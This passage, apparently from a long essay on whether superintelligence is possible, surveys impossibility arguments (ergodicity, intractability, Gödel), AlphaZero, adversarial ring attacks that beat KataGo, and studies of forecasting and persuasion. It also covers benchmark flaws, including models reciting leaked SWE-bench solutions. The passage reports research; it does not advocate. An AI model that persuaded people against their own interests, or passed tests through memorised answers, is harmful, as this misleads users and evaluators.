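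They are strict materialists, so they accept that minds are physical. They regard the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle as an unproved conjecture, but their main objection is that even if true, it wouldn't help anyone simulate a brain. To do so exactly, a programmer would need the equations that govern the brain, the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, and a description of the surroundings. They therefore argue mostly against the claim that people could build human-level AI, and only slightly against the claim that physics allows it.

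Landgrebe and Smith are surely right that nobody is going to measure a brain particle by particle, but Chalmers's emulation argument requires only approximate patterns of behaviour. They think that intelligence needs the whole system to work properly, because drugs and neurological diseases that disturb only part of the brain can badly impair thinking. This shows only that some details matter. People go on thinking even though neurons die and brain chemistry changes throughout the day.

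Another argument is that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events, and so couldn't forecast what happens in an open environment. But people can't forecast it either, and a simulated engineer who handled surprises as well as a real one would be just as intelligent.

### Ergodicity

The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, a thousand rolls of one die and a single roll of a thousand dice both average about 3.5. An ergodic process also has no separate regions that permanently trap whatever starts in them.

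Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. These average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, which multiplies their wealth by about 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round.

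The difference becomes extreme over time. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected final wealth is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses ends up with 52 cents. Only about 14% of players finish with more than they started with. The average grows because a very few lucky players win enormous sums.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A developer who trains a system on past data can expect it to work on new data if both come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as common in the new data as in the old. They argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution of new data will always differ from that of the old, and good results in training do not guarantee good results on new data.

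However, the gamble is easy to model, as the arithmetic above shows, so non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that real complex systems are not this simple.

A non-ergodic system can still be learned. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins at random, which land heads 90% and 10% of the time, and tosses it forever. This process is non-ergodic because the share of heads in any one sequence settles at 90% or 10%, while the average over many sequences is 50%. A predictor that has learned how such sequences work should give heads a 50% chance on the first toss, then raise that to 82% after seeing one head and 89% after two.

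Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that any network trained well enough to predict the next item in a sequence must learn to adapt like this, because adapting reduces its errors. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences, some of them from non-ergodic sources. As the networks processed more of each sequence, their errors fell along the mathematically predicted curve. Riechers and colleagues limit the result to sequences from the same mixture of sources as the training data. The network could still mispredict a third coin that was absent from its training data. The difficulty for a learner therefore comes from unfamiliar sources, which can occur whether or not a process is ergodic.

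The theory of AIXI doesn't assume ergodicity. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* allows environments with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes. It assumes only that the true environment is one of those the agent considers, and AIXI considers every computable environment.

The theory does give weaker guarantees in such environments. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes traps, sets of states that an agent can enter but never leave. An agent that explores enough to be sure of eventually acting as well as possible will eventually ruin itself. An agent that explores less, as AIXI may, can miss the best way to act. People face the same choice between safety and knowledge, so traps are no reason to think that machines must do worse than people.

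### Learning without a model of the brain

Some defenders of neural networks answer Landgrebe and Smith with the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. The theorems show that for any continuous function on a bounded region, and any margin of error above zero, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region. These defenders argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what they do, some network approximates it.

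Landgrebe and Smith have good replies to this. The theorems show that a suitable network exists, but not that training on limited data will find it. They also apply only to a fixed function on a bounded region, while the situations people face keep changing. Mathematicians have known since 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, and nobody takes this as evidence that polynomials could think.

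A better answer is that a machine can be intelligent without containing a model of a human being. Chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling how grandmasters think. Developers train a network by adjusting it until it performs well, without writing down equations for the skill they want. Landgrebe and Smith would call the result a huge implicit model, and they deny that such a model could capture a complex system as a whole. But to outperform people at a task, a machine only needs to capture what matters for that task.

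Landgrebe and Smith's own account of intelligence makes their conclusion harder to defend. They define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to new, non-ergodic situations without preparation, and they say the brain has this ability. As materialists, they must accept that a physical system does this. If the brain manages with partial models of the world, a computer might too. If the brain uses a process that involves no models, engineers might be able to build a device that works the same way. Landgrebe and Smith need to rule out both possibilities, and the difficulty of modelling the whole brain doesn't do that.

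Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests with fresh material will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". The AI proofs of long-open conjectures in 2026 count against this, since no training data could have contained the proofs. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and that they mainly had dialogue and practical life in mind. That would be reasonable, but it is a much narrower claim. They also cite audits of contaminated benchmarks, though they accept that a flawed test doesn't show that an ability is missing.

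Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, predicts that current models can't solve insight problems that have no known answer, though they can repeat known solutions from the web. He illustrates insight problems with a chessboard that has lost two opposite corners. The task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares. Someone could try one arrangement after another, but it is much quicker to notice that every domino covers one square of each colour. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and the task is impossible.

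The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against this, unless all of them could be found without insight. Roitblat warns that a correct solution doesn't show how a system found it, so the system might have searched through many possibilities. But the definitions of superintelligence concern what a system does, not how it does it. Roitblat thinks general intelligence may be achievable, but only after new discoveries.

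### Whether learning from people is intractable

Even if a machine needs no model of the brain, training it might take an impossible amount of time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that learning human-like behaviour from examples is intractable, which means that the resources it needs grow too fast with the complexity of the situations for anyone to supply them. For instance, if the number of steps doubled with each extra bit needed to describe a situation, 300 bits would take about 10^90 steps. They still accept that thinking may be a form of computation, and so that human-level AI is possible in principle.

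Their proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has a large supply of examples. Each one pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Ingenia wants a program that behaves in a human-like way and has several advantages over real engineers:

- The data contain no errors or bias.
- Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that does the job, and fits in the available memory, is certain to exist.
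- The program has to choose human-like behaviour only slightly more often than chance. If 5 out of 100 possible actions are human-like, it has to do a little better than 5%.
- The method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

The proof compares Ingenia's task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the examples are strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that this problem is NP-hard. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve NP-hard problems in general.

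Now suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did noticeably better than guessing, the labels would have to be predictable. If repeated attempts failed, the labels would almost certainly be unpredictable. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so it can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human-like in casual tests but fail in rigorous ones.

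*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a serious flaw in this argument. Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that can learn from any examples a computer could efficiently generate, including the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that this problem has "no special connection to human cognition". A method could therefore learn human behaviour very well and still be useless on strings whose labels come from a cryptographic code.

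Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things computers already do. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. If we replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels", every step of the proof stays the same, and the conclusion is that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. The proof would even show that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

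Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers must face a harder task than Ingenia, their hypothetical engineer, who has perfect data. Guerzhoy replies that Ingenia's task is easier in some ways but much harder in another, because it requires success on arbitrary examples. The theorem therefore sets no minimum on the difficulty of the real task.

A repaired proof would have to consider inductive biases, which are a learner's built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs well. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody may ever find suitable biases for general intelligence. But children learn to behave like people partly by watching people, so evolution must have given them biases that are good enough.

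Someone might repair the proof by arguing that people can follow any algorithm, including an encryption method, so some human behaviour is as hard to learn as a code. Guerzhoy doubts that people can follow every algorithm in their heads. They would often need pen and paper, and if the training data include the written steps, the learning problem may become much easier. If the data leave out a secret key, no learner could predict the encrypted message, but another person couldn't either.

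The claim about decoys also fits poorly with what language models do. They predict the next word or word piece in human writing, from tens of thousands of options, far more often than chance. The theorem is about how the resources needed grow as situations become more complex, so no single system can strictly refute it. But it is hard to see why systems that predict this well should count as failing a standard of slightly better than chance.

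Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is feasible. Even if it isn't feasible, people might still be able to build a superintelligence, because a machine can exceed human performance without behaving like a human. A chess program that always chose the move a grandmaster would make would play only as well as the grandmaster.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human minds can do something that no computer can. His argument uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system S that includes enough arithmetic, a sentence that in effect states "S cannot prove this sentence". If S is consistent,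 it can't prove the sentence, and since that is what the sentence states, the sentence is true.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* reconstructs Lucas's reasoning. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system, so it has a Gödel sentence that it can't prove. A person can see that this sentence is true, so the person's mind isn't that machine. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas thought this argument could rule out any specific machine proposed as a model of the mind.

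The main problem is that a person can see only that if S is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. S can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person also needs to know that S is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if human reasoning is such a system, people can't prove the consistency of their own reasoning either.

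Lucas replied that people are consistent in the sense that matters. They make mistakes, but they give up a contradiction when they notice it. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could prove anything, whereas people don't believe just anything. But someone with a contradiction hidden deep in their beliefs might never draw such conclusions from it. Mathematicians have also missed errors for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error until 1890.

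Lucas also pointed out that Gerhard Gentzen had proved the consistency of arithmetic by reasoning from outside it. Lucas recognised that such a proof needs further assumptions, whose own consistency is open to question. And people can reason from outside a system of arithmetic much more easily than from outside their own minds.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected instead that someone has to understand a machine's program to construct its Gödel sentence, and people may be machines whose programs are too complicated for them to understand. C. H. Whiteley suggested that people have limits similar to a machine's, and gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can assert this truth without contradicting themselves and Lucas can't, but nobody would conclude from this that he was less intelligent than they were.

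In 1994, the physicist Roger Penrose offered a version that tries to derive a contradiction from the idea that a person is a machine. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, meaning it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, the system that adds to F the assumption that I am F. I therefore know the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove this sentence, and by assumption I can't prove anything that F′ can't.

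Chalmers thinks the weakest step is the claim that I know my own reasoning is sound, and he argues that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. Penrose answered that he meant only the truths that mathematicians regard as "unassailable", not everything they believe. McDermott found this too vague. Mathematicians may feel certain of something and still be wrong.

Most experts reject these arguments. The philosopher Raatikainen lists Hilary Putnam, George Boolos, Martin Davis, Solomon Feferman and Stewart Shapiro among those who have found them flawed. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel rejected the second possibility, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

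Even if Lucas were right, his argument wouldn't exclude superintelligence under most of the definitions. He said it shows only that a mind is better than a given machine in one respect. A machine that couldn't recognise its own Gödel sentence could still outperform people at virtually every other task, though it wouldn't meet Good's definition, which allows no exceptions. Penrose thinks that human understanding depends on undiscovered physics in the brain, perhaps in tiny structures called microtubules. Engineers might be able to use that physics too, as Chalmers pointed out about any unusual process in the brain.

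### What an impossibility proof would need

A proof that human-level AI is impossible would have to define exactly what the machine must do and show that this is too hard in the actual world, not just in some imaginable one. It would have to cover every method people could use, including those with well-chosen inductive biases, and explain why the obstacle doesn't affect brains. A proof that only superintelligence is impossible would have to identify an obstacle that lets people reach their present level but stops any machine from going much higher.

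Results about computational difficulty rarely meet these conditions, because most of them concern the worst case. A problem is intractable if no fast method solves every instance of it, but particular instances may still be easy. Guerzhoy gives the example of SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that a given set of constraints is satisfied. SAT is NP-hard, but a simple method solves it quickly when each constraint involves at most two variables, and engineers routinely solve many much less restricted instances with thousands of variables.

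*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues from complexity theory that discovering proofs is inherently difficult, but notes that this would matter much less if the cases people care about turned out to be much easier than the worst case. Human mathematicians have found proofs for thousands of years despite this difficulty.

Some impossibility proofs do cover every method and every instance. Suppose someone encrypts a message with a random secret key as long as the message and uses the key only once. Every message of that length could have produced the same encrypted text, so the text reveals only the message's length. No superintelligence could recover the message without the key or some other clue. But people can't either, so this limit doesn't prevent a machine from greatly exceeding the best human performance.

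## Machines that surpass people at a single task

Machines have been beating the best human players at board games since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Games are the clearest tests of whether a machine can surpass people, because the rules are exact, nobody disputes who won, and talented people have spent their lives trying to play well.

### Learning without human games

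Google DeepMind's early versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of human games of Go. In 2016, one of them beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a later version that learned without human games, so its skill can't be explained as skill borrowed from people with speed added. It started with random moves and played only against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. After 40 days it was stronger than the version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top player.

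Two months later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, and called the program AlphaZero. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. To choose a move, the program explores many continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

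l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the predicted result and z is the actual one. For each move a, pₐ is the probability the network gave it before the search, and πₐ is the probability the search gave it. If the network predicted +0.5 and the program then lost, the first term is (−1.5)², or 2.25. If the network gave a move 10% and the search raised that to 60%, the second term pushes the network's probability for that move upwards. The last term keeps θ, the network's adjustable numbers, from growing too large.

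This loop uses no human teachers. The rules determine the result, and looking ahead usually produces better choices than the network's first guesses, so the network usually has slightly better choices to copy. A learner that can check results independently can identify mistakes that a pure imitator would copy from its teacher, so it isn't limited by the teacher's ability. In Chalmers's terms, self-play is an extendible method, at least until looking ahead stops improving on the network's choices.

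AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training, though DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programmers complained that Stockfish had too little memory and a fixed time limit of one minute per move. The complaints concern whether the match was a fair comparison of the two programs, both of which were already far stronger than any person.

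### How large the gap is

Elo ratings turn the results of games into a scale on which only the differences between players' ratings matter. A player rated D points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game on average, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. A player with a 200-point lead should score about 76% of the available points.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives the fully trained AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. The World Economic Forum (2017) put Ke Jie at about 3,700. The 1,485-point gap implies that Ke would win about one game in 5,000. This estimate shouldn't be taken literally, because AlphaGo Zero's rating comes mostly from games against other programs and Ke's from games against people.

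Chess ratings have the same problem, because different lists don't share a scale. Magnus Carlsen led the human list in May 2026 with 2,840, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). In February, Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, rated Stockfish 18 at 3,612 on a single processor. If these ratings were on one scale, Carlsen could expect about two draws and 98 losses in a hundred games. But Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the same program at 3,829 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting pieces and 4,093 in another. The current version, Stockfish 19, gains up to 44 more points in the project's own tests.

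A time handicap gives a better idea of the gap between the program and the human champion than the difference between their ratings. The developers of Stockfish 11, a much older version, estimated that on an ordinary four-core processor it would need only a thousandth of the champion's time to play about as well. That is about seven seconds if the champion has two hours for a game. This is an estimate and not the result of a match.

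### Whether people can learn what the machine knows

AlphaZero plays chess so much better than people that it may use ideas they can't understand, but it certainly uses some human ideas too. During training, it discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings on its own. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts correspond closely to patterns inside AlphaZero's network.

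In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that people don't already have. They represented a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a simple direction that was consistently stronger in the preferred line.

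The researchers then applied two filters. The first kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if patterns in AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than patterns in games between people did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, including current or former world champions, took part in the experiment. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

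| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, which provoked the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of the opponent's king, which made it worth giving up the queen a few moves later for a lasting advantage. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the grandmaster missed the combination. On new puzzles based on the same concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

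Schut and colleagues fairly call the study a proof of concept. It included only four grandmasters, and no comparison group studied other puzzles, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. The teachability filter also limited the experiment to ideas that a weaker artificial player had already learned, so the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could absorb.

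In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper layers. This gives some reason to think that much of a program's knowledge is unlike ours, though people might still be able to learn patterns that don't match any existing human concept.

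These results fit Deutsch's view that people could understand anything a machine understands, at least for the ideas tested. They also show that this ability does little to help people compete, because a player can understand an idea when someone points it out but fail to find it in a game. After studying the solutions, the grandmasters still missed more than half of the new puzzles, even with unlimited time to think.

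### Superhuman programs that lose to strange play

A program that is very strong on average can also have surprising weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. Their program practised against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning, and it could query that copy's network on any position. It won 97% of its games when KataGo was set to play well above the best human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

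Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. It defeats KataGo by letting it build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before it loses the whole group. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

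KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then almost stopped winning, but it started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which lacks the old network's built-in focus on local patterns. The new network also lost to ring attacks, so the old design wasn't the cause. The table below gives results from both studies for the other versions.

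| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no repair | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on rings | Adapted ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of this training | Adapted ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
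| After nine rounds of repair | Newly trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |

Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman when it searches at least 64 positions per move. By that standard, every attack in the table beat a superhuman program in a large share of games. The repairs helped. Attackers found it harder to win when KataGo searched more, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might make attacks impractical. But KataGo kept losing to variations of what people recognise as the same trick.

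Calling a program "superhuman on average" leaves out its worst games and the opponents who look for them. Professionals lose to KataGo, KataGo loses to the attacker, and the attacker loses to amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle, because Elo ratings place players in a single order of strength.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself rarely faces plans it would never choose. The training that freed AlphaZero from the limits of human players may therefore have left programs like it without some of the knowledge human players have.

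People might have similar weaknesses, but nobody can look for them by playing millions of games against a frozen copy of a Go champion, and a real champion who lost twice to the same trick would be ready for it the next time. Still, even with many examples to learn from, KataGo failed to learn something that beginners can pick up in a few minutes. If a definition of superintelligence requires reliable superiority, high average scores aren't enough to meet it.

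### How much better than people it is possible to be

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because two players who make no mistakes always draw, and most children soon learn to make none. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against a child who has learned this.

The best chess and Go programs play far better than the best people, so both games leave a great deal of room above human skill. The programs haven't reached the limit either, since the chess program Stockfish 19 wins more than three times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it loses. But most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, so even a perfect player might win few games against today's best programs from the normal starting position.

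Forecasting may leave machines much less room to surpass people, because some events are hard to predict however clever the forecaster is. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the best possible forecast from the available information is 70%. Its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If a person says 60%, the expected score is 0.22, so even an ideal forecaster would improve on it by only 0.01. A machine could gain more if it found information that people had missed, but nobody knows how much of that there is.

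In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think few real-world tasks resemble chess, and that in many important ones people are already close to the limit set by chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Genewein and colleagues accept that AGI could turn out to be a "normal technology" in this sense, with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

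The forecasting prediction was still correct in October 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from its ForecastBench test. The test asks people and language models the same questions about events that haven't happened yet. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 after adjustment for question difficulty. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and lower scores are better. The institute extrapolated the models' progress and expected them to match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

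GPT-4.5 is now an old model, so its score is weak evidence about current ones. But a tie between AI and human forecasters wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict only that AI won't do clearly better. The test also includes many questions on subjects like economic data, which may be easier for machines to forecast than elections or wars. A large and lasting lead over teams of superforecasters on geopolitical questions would refute the prediction.

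The claim about persuasion looks less secure. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or the model. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) found that an AI model persuaded quiz takers more often than human persuaders did, even though the humans could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers were paid for correct answers, and they earned less when the AI argued for wrong ones.

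That is a small case of persuading people to act against their own interests. However, the human persuaders in both studies were ordinary participants, not trained negotiators or con artists, and losing a small bonus is very different from handing over life savings. The results are evidence against the idea that machines are poor persuaders, but they don't yet refute a prediction about trained persuaders and serious stakes.

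Tasks without headroom also create a problem for definitions of superintelligence. If a system has to greatly exceed the best humans at virtually every task, then enough tasks like noughts and crosses would make superintelligence impossible by definition. It seems more sensible to count only tasks on which it is possible in principle to do much better than the best humans. Even where there is little headroom on each question, a machine could answer a million questions in the time a person takes to answer one.

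### From many single tasks to general superiority

Machines have surpassed people at chess, Go, shogi and many other tasks. One argument for superintelligence infers from these victories that machines will eventually surpass people at everything, but this inference is weak because the tasks are not a random sample. Researchers choose tasks that have clear rules and an easy way to measure success, and these features also make a task easier for a machine to learn. Even a long list of these victories is therefore weak evidence about how machines will perform on tasks without those features.

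How machines beat people is better evidence about superintelligence than how often they do. Deep Blue evaluated chess positions using features that people had chosen, and it couldn't play any other game. A thousand more programs built this way would mainly show that engineers can solve many problems one at a time.

AlphaZero used the same network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. Silver and colleagues point out that Go suits this type of network unusually well because the rules of Go are the same everywhere on the board. Chess suits it less well, because a pawn can move two squares only from its starting square and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Success at chess is therefore better evidence that the method is general than success at another game like Go would have been.

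DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, calls AlphaZero's learning general, "albeit limited to three games", and notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Only the training method is general, not the networks it produced. In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest judging generality by how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows. By that standard the trained chess network is narrow, because it can't use its extensive knowledge of chess to learn to negotiate a contract.

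The method also depends on conditions that most work doesn't meet. AlphaZero trained on nearly three billion positions for each game it learned. It could generate them because a computer can apply the rules of chess perfectly in a tiny fraction of a second and check who won. Training a program to treat patients this way would require a simulation that responds as real patients do. Mathematics is closer to chess in this respect, since a computer can check a formal proof.

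A general method doesn't always beat a specialised one. Stockfish's developers have tuned it for chess for many years, and although it now evaluates positions with a neural network, it keeps its specialised search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, takes a more general approach. On one of Banks's lists for shuffled chess, Stockfish 18 has 4,093 points and Leela has 4,080, a difference within the margin of error. The more general approach has therefore roughly matched the specialised one at chess, which is enough for an argument about possibility.

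People could therefore build superhuman systems for many more tasks that leave room to outperform humans and have a fast, reliable test of success. A large enough collection of such systems could add up to a superintelligence if every important cognitive task were like this, but many aren't. The collection would also have to handle problems that none of its parts had been trained to solve, and single-task victories provide little evidence of that ability. Language models provide more, because one trained network attempts thousands of different tasks, though it is much better at some than at others.

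## Test scores and their trends

People compare language models by their scores on benchmarks. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. Someone who concludes that it is good at science assumes that the answer key is right, that the model worked out the answers instead of remembering them, and that the questions are a fair sample of science. To conclude that the model is generally intelligent, they must also assume that it would do well at tasks quite unlike exam questions. To argue for superintelligence, they must also assume that the scores still measure ability above the level of the best people.

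### Flawed tests and leaked answers

From 2024 until early 2026, developers of new models usually reported a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source projects. A model receives the report or request, along with the project's code from before the programmers changed it, and has to write its own change. Hidden tests then check whether the new code works.

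OpenAI published this set in 2024 and gave its reasons for abandoning it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, most often hidden tests that rejected correct solutions. In one case, the tests failed any solution that lacked a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned.

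About 82 of the 500 problems were nearly impossible to solve from the description alone, so even a perfect programmer might have scored only about 84%. The best reported score was 80.9%.

Flaws like these make models look worse than they are, but leaked answers inflate their scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description left out. It had learned about the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, each from a different company, about the problems. All three reproduced specific details of some problems or their solutions, and Gemini 3 Flash recited one solution when given only the problem's ID number.

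OpenAI recommended a newer, harder set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% of them must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests accept incomplete work, and models may also have guessed or remembered requirements that the descriptions omitted.

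Landgrebe and Smith cite the first audit and give further reasons to distrust the scores. When researchers deleted wrong options from multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess the missing options, which is hard to explain unless they had been trained on the questions. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such contamination in all circumstances. Some developers also privately entered many versions of a model in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, and published only the best result. This inflates scores even without any other cheating. If ten versions are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

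Landgrebe and Smith link these problems to their argument about non-ergodicity, but they concede that a bad test doesn't show that an ability is absent. They also accept that models keep improving on tests that resist contamination, though the gains are smaller.

### Skill and the ability to learn

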